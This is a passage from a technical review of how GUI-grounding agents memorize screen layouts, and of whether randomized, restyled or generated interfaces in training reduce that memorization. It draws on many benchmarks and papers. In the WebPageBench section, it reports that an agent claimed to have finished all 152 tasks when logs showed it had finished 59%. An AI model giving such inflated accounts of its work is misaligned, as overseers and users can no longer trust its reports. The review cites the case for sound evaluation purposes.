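On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Cursor scored 56.5% when based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 58.1% when based on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, compared with 50.1% for GTA1. It used about 8,000 training examples, while GTA1 used 64,000. On OSWorld, with OpenAI's o3 as the planner, the Qwen-based version completed 57.1% of full desktop tasks within 50 steps. GTA1-7B completed 53.1% with the same planner and up to 100 steps.

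Much of GUI-Cursor's gain on ScreenSpot-Pro comes from zooming in. After its first guess on a large screenshot, it crops the image around that point and continues in the crop. Without cropping, the Qwen-based version scored 45.3%, less than GTA1, which had trained at a higher resolution. Giving GTA1 a similar crop raised its score to 54.0%, 2.5 points below GUI-Cursor with cropping.

The model also rarely corrects itself. Not counting the first guess before cropping, it made more than one move in 0.5% of ScreenSpot-v2 tasks and 9.4% of ScreenSpot-Pro tasks. It missed more than 40% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets, so it must have accepted a wrong position after at most one such move in roughly a third of all ScreenSpot-Pro tasks.

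A model can only correct a remembered position if it can tell that the cursor is in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues tested this by showing models a red box and a black cursor on a white background and asking whether the cursor was inside the box. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without further training, did well near the center of the image but poorly toward the edges, where toolbars and sidebars usually are. GUI-Cursor did better, though it had not been trained on this question. The tests did not measure how often the model corrects a first guess that landed on a button's old spot, so they don't show whether this ability helps against layout memorization.

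## How are interfaces varied for training?

If an agent can click Save correctly by remembering the button's usual position, neither SFT nor RL on a fixed set of screens rewards it for reading the label. Interface domain randomization varies the screens so that remembering the position is no longer enough to click correctly. The methods range from shifting a screenshot horizontally to generating new applications.

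### The objective

Suppose that on a recorded screen s, the instruction g refers to the element e. Training draws a random alteration T, applies it to the screen, and finds c_T(e), the point where e is now. It then minimizes

L = E_(g, s, e) E_T [−ln π(c_T(e) | g, T(s))].

The first E is an average over the recorded examples. The second is an average over the alterations and is the only addition to the SFT loss. In RL, the software rewards clicks inside e's new box, and training maximizes the average reward. In both cases, the correct element stays the same and the correct coordinates move with it.

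The formula makes sense only if e is still the right answer on the altered screen. This means e must be visible and clickable, no other element may fit the instruction equally well, and clicking e must have the same effect as before. The software must also track e's new position. Recoloring the editor's toolbar meets these conditions as long as the text stays readable. A shuffle that separates the word "Email" from its text box violates them, because nobody can tell which box the instruction "click the Email box" means.

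The alterations also have to vary independently of one another. Suppose the editor has five themes, and the developer gives each theme its own fixed order of buttons. Save no longer stays in one place, but a model can learn that it comes third in the dark theme and first in the light one, and so find it by color without reading the label. Drawing the order independently of the theme prevents this. Training repeatedly on a handful of saved versions carries a similar risk, since a large model can memorize that many layouts. Drawing a new alteration each time a screen comes up avoids that, but requires rendering during training.

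### From shifted screenshots to new applications

The table shows which kinds of memory still lead to the right click after each alteration. "Recognition by color" means identifying an application by its colors and then recalling its layout.

| Alteration | Absolute position | Arrangement | Recognition by color | Sequence of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting or cropping the image | Fails | Still works | Still works | Still works |
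| New colors and fonts | Mostly works | Still works | Fails | Still works |
| Reordering elements | Fails | Fails within the shuffled group | Fails within the shuffled group | Still works |
| Device and app settings | Often fails | Sometimes fails | Sometimes fails | Sometimes fails |
| Generating new applications | Fails, apart from common conventions | Fails, apart from common conventions | Fails | Often fails |

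Shifting and cropping require only the screenshot and the recorded point. If a crop starts at (u, v), measures w by h pixels, and fills a screen of W by H pixels after enlargement, a target at (x, y) moves to

((x − u) × W/w, (y − v) × H/h).

Cropping 400 pixels from the left edge of a screenshot without enlarging the rest moves Save from (1220, 40) to (820, 40). The other buttons move by the same amount, so Save still comes just after Export. An agent could keep using its remembered coordinates by measuring how far the toolbar has moved and correcting for it.

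Theme augmentation changes colors and fonts through the stylesheet, the part of a web page that sets its appearance. Changing the colors makes them useless for recognizing an application, but the correct click stays in the same place. If the Save button looks different in every version but never moves, its position becomes a more dependable cue than its appearance. Theme augmentation without shuffling could therefore strengthen layout memorization, although this is a prediction from the training objective, not a measured effect. Larger fonts move elements because text wraps onto new lines and pushes down whatever is below, but the order stays the same.

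A program reorders a page by editing the DOM (document object model), the tree of elements from which a browser draws the page. Shuffling the three buttons in the editor's toolbar raises the entropy of Save's position from zero to ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. An agent that remembers the toolbar but ignores the labels then hits Save one time in three. The toolbar stays at the top right unless the program also moves larger blocks, so the agent still benefits from knowing the general area. The program also can't shuffle everything, because some instructions depend on order, such as one to click the first search result.

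Changing device and app settings, such as window size, zoom, text size, language and dark mode, rearranges a screen the way real software does. A narrow window might fold the editor's toolbar into a menu, which moves Save and adds a step before the agent can click it. Unlike a simple shuffle, changing settings can therefore disrupt a memorized sequence of actions.

A newly generated application changes the wording, layout, colors and task steps all at once. Only the conventions that its generator repeats stay the same, such as a search box at the top of every page. A new application also has no original version to compare it with, which makes it harder to tell which changes helped the agent.

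### One recorded click in GUI-DR

Wang and colleagues made the altered pages of *GUI-Perturbed* with a program called GUI-DR, which can also produce training data. It starts from a single recorded step in Mind2Web, such as a click on the Submit button of a form. The recording contains the action, a description of the target, the box around it, and the page itself, saved as one file with its text, styles and images. GUI-DR then processes the step as follows:

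1. It opens the saved page in a browser that it controls through Playwright, a tool for operating browsers from code.
2. It alters the page. For a restyled version, it picks a random theme, such as "neobrutalism" (thick outlines and flat, bright colors) or "glassmorphism" (translucent panels), adds the theme's stylesheet, and shuffles the DOM. For other versions, it shrinks the page or the text instead.
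3. It finds the target's new box, using the description and the old box.
4. It finds the nearest element that a user can interact with, works out the direction from there to the target, and fills in templates for the direct and relational instructions.
5. It takes a screenshot and saves it with the new box and both instructions.

A second model, Holo2-30B-A3B, then filters the training data. The largest training set has 24,935 examples, drawn from eight versions of each page: the original, five restyled versions, one with smaller text and one at 70% zoom.

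GUI-DR always changes a page's theme and shuffles its layout together, so training on its pages can't separate the effects of the two. It also saves at most five shuffled versions of a page, few enough for a model to memorize. Fine-tuning on these data did not make UI-TARS-1.5 more robust, but wrong labels could also explain this.

### Where the labels go wrong

Wang and colleagues reviewed their test pages by hand, and their criteria show the errors that can occur when a program alters a page and relabels it.

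Changing the style or order of elements can cover the target button with another element. The target's bounding box is then correct according to the DOM, but the screenshot shows something else there. The reviewers accepted slight overlaps and also checked that the box was centered on the target.

The target may also have a duplicate, since many pages contain several buttons with the same text. A direct instruction gives only the element's text and type, so it doesn't distinguish between them. On the original page, a person might have told two Submit buttons apart by the form each belonged to. If a shuffle destroys that grouping, training still marks one button as correct and penalizes a click on the other, even though the model has no information to tell them apart.

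Finally, randomization may make the target implausible. The reviewers required its text and surroundings to be realistic, and rejected pages that looked extremely unrealistic. Text boxes are especially vulnerable because they are often identified only by a nearby label. In one of the test examples, a model told to click the "First Name" text box clicked the label above it. If a shuffle moves such labels away from their boxes, the model will learn that labels are unreliable, when randomization is meant to teach it to rely on them.

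Wrong labels can restore a position prior. If a program randomly shuffles a toolbar with ten slots but fails to find the target button's new position in 5% of cases, it may keep the button's old bounding box as the label. The old slot is then the labeled answer in 14.5% of examples (5% plus a tenth of the other 95%), compared with 9.5% for each of the other slots, so a model that ignores the screen would do best by clicking the old slot.

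A filter model checked the 25,000 training examples, which were too many to review by hand like the 390 test steps. Wang and colleagues call this rejection sampling, which presumably means that they kept an example only if the filter model's click landed in the labeled box. This catches many wrong labels, but it also removes correct examples that are too hard for the filter model, which scores 66.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. If the model itself relies on familiar positions, it will fail more often on shuffled pages and remove the examples that best discourage memorization. It could also approve a wrong label by clicking the button's old position. The paper doesn't report what share of examples the filter rejected from each version, which would help to check for these problems.

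### Why a whole recording can't be relabeled this way

GUI-DR treats every click as a separate example. A program could apply the same theme to every page in a ten-step recording and find each target's new bounding box, but the recorded actions would be correct only if the altered website still required them.

Changing the layout of a saved page often makes the recorded actions wrong. If the recording includes scrolling down to a button, that button may already be visible at 70% zoom, so the scroll becomes a mistake. If shuffling the page's elements moves the button further down, the agent has to scroll where the person in the recording did not. A saved page has no working website behind it, so there is no way to check what an unrecorded action would lead to. The agent's input can also include its earlier clicks and written reasoning, and a phrase like "the option in the left sidebar" becomes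 false when the sidebar moves.

Some interface changes require a different kind of action, so updating the coordinates of a recorded click is not enough. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova et al., 2026) shows the same train booking with two kinds of date control. In one, the agent clicks a day in a pop-up calendar. In the other, it types the date into a field in the required numeric format.

To vary whole tasks, developers need a working application that responds to any action and a way to check the result regardless of which steps the agent took. The agent, or a stronger one, can then produce a new series of steps in each version of the application.

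### Applications with adjustable interfaces

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six applications: a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. A plain-text settings file controls each one. The calendar's file sets the colors, fonts, text sizes, button corners and padding, page width and spacing between elements. It also holds the calendar's events, so a researcher can change the content too. The software compares the application's complete final state with the desired one, so an agent fails if it adds the right event but also deletes another. Each copy needs less than 10 megabytes of memory, so many versions can run at once.

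The experiments used eight preset versions, including a dark theme, a hard-to-read script font, long descriptions and German text. On 15 short tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded 41% of the time in the default version and 5% in the dark one. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that lower contrast may be the reason, but their test of screen sizes complicates this:

| Screen size | Default theme | Dark theme |
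|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 6% |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 61% |
| 480 × 320 | 48% | 47% |

The dark theme had the same colors at every size, so contrast alone can't explain why it mattered only on the largest screen. The result also isn't a sign of position memory, because changing colors leaves the buttons in place and an agent that relied on remembered positions would have done equally well in both themes. GPT-4o, which could also read the accessibility tree, succeeded 78% of the time in the default version and 81% in the dark one.

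The page width and spacing settings in the calendar's file can move elements, but no setting in the file changes the order of the buttons. OpenApps in this form is therefore better suited to theme augmentation than to layout shuffling. Ullrich and colleagues propose training agents on some versions and testing them on others to study memorization, but their experiments only test existing agents.

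WebPageBench goes further by replacing the controls themselves. It has six imitation websites in Russian, for shopping, books, groceries, train tickets, hotels and documents. Its settings cover eight controls and the color theme, with 33 implementations in all. A hotel guest counter, for example, can be a pop-up, a pair of plus and minus buttons, a drop-down list or a row of buttons. Emelyanov and colleagues wrote 65 tasks by hand and made 87 variants from 25 of them. All but five variants change only one setting. The researchers also removed brand names and revealing web addresses so a model can't recognize a well-known site and recall how to use it.

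The website records the same event when the agent selects two guests, whichever guest counter is on the page. The task succeeds if the record contains all required events. Scoring therefore doesn't need bounding boxes or coordinates, which avoids the labeling errors that GUI-DR has to filter out.

The record also shows that an agent's own report would be a poor reward for RL. GPT-5.6-luna, using the browser-control program OpenManus, reported that it had finished all 152 tasks, but according to the record it had finished only 59% of them.

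WebPageBench defines each control's sensitivity as the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on their variants. The published results combine originals and variants, so no sensitivity figures are available yet. Even a large difference would not by itself show layout memorization, because a different control can require more steps or a harder action, such as typing a date instead of clicking it.

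### Generated screens and applications

Adjustable applications offer many versions of a few programs. Code-writing models can instead produce many different programs, or many separate screens.

Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, generated screens for Jedi, a set of 4 million grounding examples. They divide interfaces into icons, components and layouts, and collect each separately. The icons come from open-source projects, popular websites and the files of installed programs. For components, a language model adapts sample code from a standard component library to a purpose, such as turning a slider into an air-conditioning control. A browser then draws the component, and the code supplies the exact position of every part. The layouts come from professional design templates and screenshots of real software. A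 component drawn this way doesn't appear in its usual place within a familiar application, so a model has little layout to memorize.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate working websites in *INFINITEWEB*. They worry that language models tend to produce similar-looking pages, which an agent could overfit to, so their system starts each website from a short description, such as "online bookstore", and a screenshot of a real page from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. One model extracts the colors, fonts and spacing from the screenshot. Another chooses a layout by picking one option for each of five aspects, such as how to arrange the content and how densely to pack it. The prompt lists between 4 and 8 options per aspect, which allows 4,000 combinations in total. But the model picks options that seem to suit the page instead of drawing at random, so it may use a few combinations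 most of the time. Each website costs about $1.93 to generate.

In *GUI-GENESIS*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) aim for fidelity more than variety. Their system has an agent attempt a task in a real WeChat mini-app, a small program that runs inside the Chinese messaging app. A model then uses the screenshots to write a separate web application for that task, imitating the original's style and adding some distracting items. Even a failed attempt is useful because it shows what the app looks like. Variety comes from the 969 training tasks, each with its own application, and the system doesn't deliberately rearrange any one screen. Each application costs less than $0.30 to make on average.

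*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines 94 imitation web applications with 16 desktop programs and generates 32,112 tasks for them. One agent researches a real product and specifies its features and layout, a second writes the code, and a third tries out every control and reports errors. The tasks vary an application's content but not its interface. For example, an email program may open with an empty inbox or a long backlog. A longer inbox can move a particular message down the page, but the menus and buttons stay where they are.

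Training on data from all four systems was followed by better results on other benchmarks or real applications:

| Training data | Trained model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | Grounding model working for a general model | OSWorld | 5% | 27% |
| InfiniteWeb | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OSWorld-Verified | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| InfiniteWeb | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Online-Mind2Web | 23.0% | 28.7% |
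| InfiniteWeb | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | MobileWorld | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| GUI-Genesis | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 149 tasks in real mini-apps | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |

OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of OSWorld. Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live websites, and WebArena tests them on imitation ones. The "before" figure for Jedi comes from a general model that does its own clicking, so the gain reflects every kind of improvement in grounding.

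### Did varied layouts produce the gains?

The gains show that practice on generated interfaces can transfer to other software. They are much weaker evidence about layout memorization, because the agents also practiced new tasks and received feedback on whole attempts.

To explain the improvement, Zhang and colleagues examined tasks that UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed in every run before training and completed in every run afterwards. They attribute the change to persistence, completing workflows and avoiding loops. When asked to switch a code editor to Arabic, the untrained agent looked through part of the language list and gave up after 5 steps, while the trained one kept trying other approaches for 15 steps. In another task, the untrained agent searched for Spotify in the software store but stopped without installing it. In a third, it attached a file to an email, then spent the remaining steps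 opening and closing the file picker. None of these failures appears to come from clicking where a button used to be. However, this selection of tasks may favor changes that are easy to see in a log, and a general improvement in clicking would be less obvious.

The InfiniteWeb paper also reports training the same agent on 600 tasks from websites written by Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. The agent's scores rose by only 0.7 points on both OSWorld-Verified and Online-Mind2Web, and fell by 1.3 points on MobileWorld. The standard prompt for Claude Code also supplied a design screenshot, so varied appearance was probably not enough to produce InfiniteWeb's gains. But Claude Code's websites were smaller, with an average of 4.9 pages compared with 12.6 for InfiniteWeb's, and their functions were less complete.

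InfiniteWeb could support a cleaner comparison because it generates a website's functions separately from its pages and checks success from stored data, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Researchers could give one website several layouts while keeping the tasks and rewards the same. They could then train one agent on all the layouts and another on a single layout, with the same number of attempts for each, and compare the two.

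The comparisons published in GUI-Genesis vary the source of the reward and the number of applications. The trained agent completed 63 of the 149 real tasks, compared with 55 before RL. An agent trained in the real mini-apps completed 61, so the generated copies worked about as well as the originals, at a much lower cost. Increasing the number of generated applications from 240 to 969 steadily improved results on generated test applications. But each additional application also brought a new task, so this improvement can't be attributed to more varied screens.

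CUA-Gym comes closest to isolating variety. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, using three training sets:

- 3,000 attempts from 10 applications
- 3,000 attempts from 80 applications
- 6,000 attempts from 80 applications

Increasing the number of applications from 10 to 80, with the same number of attempts, led to what the researchers call a "modest improvement" on OSWorld-Verified. Doubling the number of attempts on the 80 applications helped substantially more. The researchers conclude that more attempts can't replace more applications, but testing this would require a fourth training set, with 6,000 attempts from the original 10 applications.

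The extra applications also brought new tasks, vocabulary and workflows, any of which could explain the modest gain. Each application kept the same interface for all its tasks, so remembered positions remained correct throughout training.

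## Does adding altered screenshots to the training data help?

Adding altered screenshots helps a little when the alterations move targets into parts of the screen where a model clicks badly. In the cleanest comparison, the benefit was about one percentage point on ScreenSpot-Pro. Wang and colleagues found no measurable benefit from training an agent on restyled, reordered and zoomed pages, but they tested only one light form of training.

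### Fine-tuning on restyled and zoomed pages

Wang and colleagues, who built the *GUI-Perturbed* test, fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B on training pages from the same program, using SFT with rank-8 LoRA. Three of the training sets had 6,500 steps each. One contained only restyled and shuffled pages, another had zoomed pages and pages with smaller text, and the third mixed all of these. A larger set had 24,935 steps. As a control, they trained on 25,000 ordinary examples from five public collections.

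Each model then answered the same 390 test steps in the same four configurations as before, for a total of 1,560 answers per version of the pages. The table gives each model's hit rate on the original pages and how many points it lost when the pages changed. The losses follow from the published counts of hits lost and gained.

| Training data | Original pages | Lost under 70% zoom | Lost under new style and order | Lost under smaller text |
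|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.5 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 6,500 steps, all alterations | 63.1% | 5.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 6,500 steps, new style and order | 63.1% | 5.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 6,500 steps, zoom and smaller text | 63.1% | 5.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 25,000 altered steps, one pass | 62.9% | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 25,000 altered steps, three passes | 61.4% | 5.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 25,000 ordinary examples, one pass | 62.9% | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

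No training set improved the average, but most of the changes are tiny. The three small sets lowered the hit rate on the original pages by 0.2 points, or about three answers in 1,560. A difference of that size can appear without any training, since the untrained model's published scores are 63.0% in the first evaluation and 63.3% in this one.

Training on zoomed pages did not reduce the loss under zoom. The model trained on zoom and smaller text lost 5.9 points, and the untrained model lost 5.5. Zoom caused a significant drop in 23 of 24 tests of the six fine-tuned models. The published figure of 27 out of 28 includes the untrained model's four tests. A half-point benefit from the training could easily have gone undetected, but one that removed most of the loss would probably have shown up.

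Smaller text is the only alteration where performance changed in the same direction for all six fine-tuned models. They all did slightly worse with it, while the untrained model did slightly better. The control's performance changed as much as the others', so training on altered pages is unlikely to be the reason. None of the individual tests was significant.

The clearest damage came from three passes over the large set. The hit rate on original pages fell by 1.9 points, and accuracy on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2 fell by about six. The length of training seems to matter more than the number of pages, because a single pass over the same 25,000 steps gave 62.9%, almost the same as the small sets. Wang and colleagues conclude instead that more data made the damage worse.

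They also report that three passes lowered accuracy on zoomed pages from 85.3% to 77.2% for direct instructions, and from 34.3% to 29.8% for relational instructions with reasoning. These drops are larger than the average drop on zoomed pages, which was only about two points, so the results they don't quote must have improved somewhat.

### What could explain the failure?

Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. In their control experiment, ordinary examples from real interfaces failed as well, so the alterations can't be the whole problem. They conclude that the bottleneck is the training recipe they tried, and they don't rule out that other training could fix these failures.

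A comparison with GTA1 strengthens their case. The control data came from the same five collections as GTA1's training data, and both models started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B. After RL, GTA1 averaged 79.3% on the original pages, while the LoRA model stayed at 62.9%, so a model can evidently learn something from these collections. But GTA1's training also used more examples and lightly cleaned some of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

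One suggested reason is that rank-8 LoRA can't change enough of the model. The UI-TARS experiment didn't try a higher rank, so it can't test this directly. Li and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by nine points using rank 8, so that rank isn't too low for every model. But their model had less GUI training to begin with, and they trained on four times as many examples for two passes. They also added LoRA matrices throughout the model, whereas the UI-TARS experiment trained only 0.042% of the parameters, which suggests that it added them to only some layers.

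Forgetting is a plausible explanation for the three-pass result, because accuracy also fell on ScreenSpot-v2, which contains no altered pages. It doesn't explain why the shorter runs didn't help, since they did little damage.

There is less support for the idea that the model learned artifacts of the alterations, such as odd styles that no real website has. The test pages came from the same program and would share many of those artifacts, so a model that had learned them should have improved on altered test pages, at least relative to the original ones. Wang and colleagues also write that altered training data caused larger drops on the alterations the model had practiced. But in their counts, the model trained for one pass on altered data and the control differ by a net two answers out of 1,560 for each kind of alteration.

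Their last explanation is that the SFT loss rewards correct coordinates without teaching how elements relate spatially. Testing this would require training the same model on the same altered pages with RL. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues later made a similar comparison with cropped screenshots.

### Mapping the places where a model clicks badly

Li and colleagues used the moving icons of *ScreenHaystack* to map where models fail. At each position on the 40-by-40 grid, they placed each of three icons (a red star, a red circle labeled "OK" and a small clock with a caption) on each of ten desktop screenshots of 3360 × 1924 pixels. For each position, the map shows the share of the 30 trials there in which the model hit the icon.

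Every model had blind zones, regions where it often missed. GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B were weak toward the right side, Qwen3-VL-32B had a weak band near the middle, and UI-Venus-Ground-7B had a narrow vertical one. Chance can't explain these zones. Qwen3-VL-8B hit about 92% of the icons overall. If it were equally accurate everywhere, about 0.6% of positions would fall below 80% accuracy by chance, but 8.2% did.

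The weakness on the right fits the finding in *Phi-Ground Tech Report* that several large training collections of rendered web pages had almost no targets on the right, where designers tend to leave room for the scroll bar.

Results on this test depend heavily on icon size. In trials, UI-TARS missed very small icons all over the screen and found large ones easily almost everywhere, so Li and colleagues chose a size in between, where location made a visible difference. The maps therefore describe targets that the model can only just make out. Li and colleagues also observed that when an icon was too small to recognize, a model might repeatedly give the same coordinates, wherever the icon was. The model seems to rely on a position prior when it can't see its target.

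To check the maps against real tasks, they marked the worst 20% of positions for each model and compared ScreenSpot-Pro targets inside and outside these regions:

| Model | Positions below 80% on the map | Average hit rate at those positions | ScreenSpot-Pro, outside weak regions | ScreenSpot-Pro, inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.2% | 70.5% | 52.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.6% | 19.5% | 54.7% | 47.6% |
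| GTA1-7B | 46.3% | 66.5% | 49.0% | 34.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 62.8% | 64.8% | 40.9% | 30.6% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 22.0% | 47.4% | 50.7% | 41.9% |

All five models did worse inside their weak regions, by 11.3 points on average. But a model's hit rate at its weak positions poorly predicted the size of this gap. Qwen3-VL-32B had by far the lowest hit rate but the smallest gap on ScreenSpot-Pro.

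Part of the gap also comes from the kinds of targets in those regions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap is 16.1 points overall but only 9.9 for icons and 7.1 for text. These figures imply that icons, which are much harder than text, make up about 51% of the targets inside its weak regions and 35% of those outside. With the same mix of targets in both, the gap would be about eight points, half the published one.

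The maps seem stable. A second set of ten backgrounds produced nearly the same weak regions for UI-Venus. Of the positions that were weak on either map, 82% were weak on both. The ScreenSpot-Pro gap was 8.6 points with the new map and 8.8 with the old one.

### Moving the same target in and out of weak regions

Li and colleagues then moved real ScreenSpot-Pro targets by sliding the whole screenshot. Pixels that leave one side reappear on the other, so for a shift of (Δx, Δy) on an image of W by H pixels, the point (x, y) moves to

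x′ = (x + Δx) mod W, y′ = (y + Δy) mod H.

If the editor's screenshot is 1280 pixels wide, sliding it 100 pixels to the right and wrapping the overflow around to the left edge moves Save from x = 1220 to x = 40. The button stays the same size and keeps the same neighbors, except at the seam where the two edges meet. This test therefore changes almost nothing but position, whereas the zoom test also changed size.

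Moving targets from good regions into weak ones lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out of weak regions raised it by 8.1 points. In the control, moving targets within the same kind of region lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points for good regions and 0.4 for weak ones.

An agent that clicks a remembered point should miss after almost any shift, including one that ends in another good region. The near-zero average change in the controls therefore suggests that these models found few ScreenSpot-Pro targets by remembering absolute positions. Instead, their ability to point varies with where the target is. However, an agent that relies on how elements are arranged relative to one another would still pass these controls.

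It is harder to explain why UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1 hit targets moved into their weak regions less often than targets that were already there. UI-TARS-1.5-7B hit 40.9% of the targets that started outside its weak regions, and moving them in lowered that by 28.8 points, to about 12%. Yet it hit 30.6% of the targets that were originally in those regions. GTA1 hit about 19% of the moved targets and 35% of the original ones. The models may find targets more easily in their usual places, which would be a position prior. But the moved targets may also have landed in worse spots within the weak regions, or closer to the seam.

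### Adding examples where the model is weak

Li and colleagues had already shown that leaving an area of the screen out of the training data makes a model miss targets there. To test a remedy, they added 23,392 altered copies to Click-100k, a public set of about 101,000 grounding examples. They made each copy by cropping and padding a screenshot, which moved the target, and then computed the target's new coordinates. One version of the data had targets moved to random places, and the other had them moved into the regions where Qwen3-VL-8B was weak.

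They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on each version and tested it on ScreenSpot-Pro, the only benchmark of real interfaces they report for the trained models:

| Training data | Examples | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.28% |
| Click-100k | about 101,000 | 59.45% |
| Click-100k plus random positions | about 124,400 | 60.38% ± 0.41 |
| Click-100k plus weak regions | about 124,400 | 61.47% ± 0.29 |

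The last two rows make the best comparison. Both models were trained on the same original examples, plus the same number of added ones with the same kind of alteration, so the difference in their results comes from where the targets were in the added examples. The model trained on Click-100k alone is a weaker comparison because it also had fewer examples and training steps. In *GUI-Perturbed*, the altered set and its control also differed in their pages, instructions and labels.

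Choosing the weak regions added 1.09 points, or about 17 of the 1,581 tasks. The advantage appeared in all three repetitions with different random seeds, so it probably isn't just luck in training, though every repetition used the same test tasks.

A small gain is roughly what one should expect, because only about 16% of ScreenSpot-Pro's targets lie in this model's weak regions, judging from its accuracies inside and outside them. Closing the whole 16-point gap between those targets and the rest would raise the overall score by just 2.6 points. If all of the 1.09 points came from targets in weak regions, accuracy there rose by nearly seven points more than with random placement. Li and colleagues don't report the accuracies inside and outside those regions after training, which would show where the gain came from. They show a before-and-after map for one background and one icon, with far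 fewer weak positions after training.

The gains were much larger in their synthetic test, where they knew exactly which positions were missing. When a whole area lacked examples, adding altered copies there raised accuracy from 77.4% to 94.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 53.9% to 82.2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. When only a range of horizontal or vertical positions was missing, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 14.4 points. In this test, they did not compare these results with adding the same number of randomly placed copies.

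All of this evidence concerns practice at clicking in parts of the screen that are rarely clicked in the original training data. Cropping and padding preserve the order of the buttons, so an agent can still rely on that order.

### Do all changes of view help?

In earlier, larger experiments with millions of training examples, *Phi-Ground Tech Report* also found that the kind of alteration matters. Random cropping lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 24.8% to 23.6%. The cropping trimmed opposite sides in proportion, so buttons kept nearly the same relative positions. Shrinking the screenshot and placing it at a random position on a white canvas raised accuracy to 32.8%.

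The second alteration moves targets but also makes them smaller, and size is the more likely reason for the gain. On ScreenSpot-v2, where targets are larger, the same training added at most 0.4 points. A separate experiment left the screenshots unaltered and chose web examples so that targets were spread evenly across the screen. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 31.5% to 33.1%, while accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 and an internal Windows test each fell by less than half a point. The 1.6-point gain is close to the effect of position in *ScreenHaystack*.

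Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on crops with both SFT and RL. Each crop kept 90% of the screenshot's width and height, always included the target, and came with exact new coordinates. The scores on ScreenSpot-Pro were:

| Training | Without crops | With ordinary crop augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.8% | 60.5% |
| RL | 63.4% | 64.0% |

RL did better than SFT, but adding crops improved both by about the same small amount. This goes against the idea that altered screenshots fail under SFT but would work well under RL, at least for alterations as mild as these crops.

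These crops do little to discourage an agent from memorizing a button's position. Suppose the editor's screenshot is 1280 by 720 pixels and Save is a button of 60 by 30 pixels, centered at (1220, 40). After a crop and enlargement, the button's center is between x = 1213 and x = 1247, and between y = 17 and y = 44. An agent that clicks (1220, 40) every time would still hit Save in about three quarters of the crops.

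Qiu and colleagues make cropping more effective by having RL compare attempts made on different crops of the same screenshot. In ordinary RL for clicking, all eight attempts at a task use the same screenshot and usually get identical rewards, so the model learns nothing from them. Their method, VISTA, gives each attempt a different crop, which raises the share of groups of attempts with both hits and misses from under 5% to about 20%. This brought the ScreenSpot-Pro score to 64.3%. Also training on the correct answer, but only when at least one attempt had succeeded, raised the score to 65.8%.

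Differences this small call for some caution. The full method scored 64.8%, 64.4% and 65.8% with two, four and eight crops per task, so adding crops didn't steadily raise the score. The researchers chose eight partly because it scored best on this same benchmark.

They also tested stability on 250 of the training examples, comparing the model's result on each original screenshot with its results on eight crops of it. The result changed from hit to miss, or the reverse, on 17.3% of crops before training, 8.3% after ordinary RL and 5.8% after VISTA. Ordinary RL, which uses no crops, therefore achieved most of the improvement, partly because a model that is nearly always right rarely changes between hit and miss.

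Qiu and colleagues also tried resizing screenshots without cropping them. The model gives coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so resizing doesn't change the correct answer. When each group of attempts included several sizes, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on ScreenSpot-Pro fell from 60.3% early in training to 52.0%, while ordinary RL ended at 61.5%. They suggest that the model needs views in which the correct coordinates change. The result fits that explanation, but it comes from a single comparison, and resizing also changes how much detail the model can see.

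A more direct approach is to train the model to pick the same place on a full screenshot and on enlarged crops of it. *Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, does this by adding a term to the training loss. According to the paper, models already recognize their targets well enough but lose focus on large, cluttered screens. Accuracy rose on several benchmarks, including by 3.80 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. The trained model runs only once per screenshot, whereas methods that zoom in at test time have to run the model several times.

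That gain is larger than the 0.7 points from ordinary crops under SFT in VISTA, but the two experiments are too different to attribute the difference to the agreement term. The term does penalize answering with a fixed screen position, because an agent that gives the same coordinates for the full screen and for an enlarged crop is pointing at two different places. However, an agent can also satisfy the term by choosing the same wrong button both times.

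## Does training on many versions of a phone or website help on a new one?

Agents trained on many versions of a phone or website do better on a new version than agents trained on one or a few. However, each extra version in these experiments also added demonstrations, which may explain much of the gain. These experiments measured whether an agent finished whole tasks, whereas the tests with altered screenshots measured single clicks.

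### An early test on Android phones

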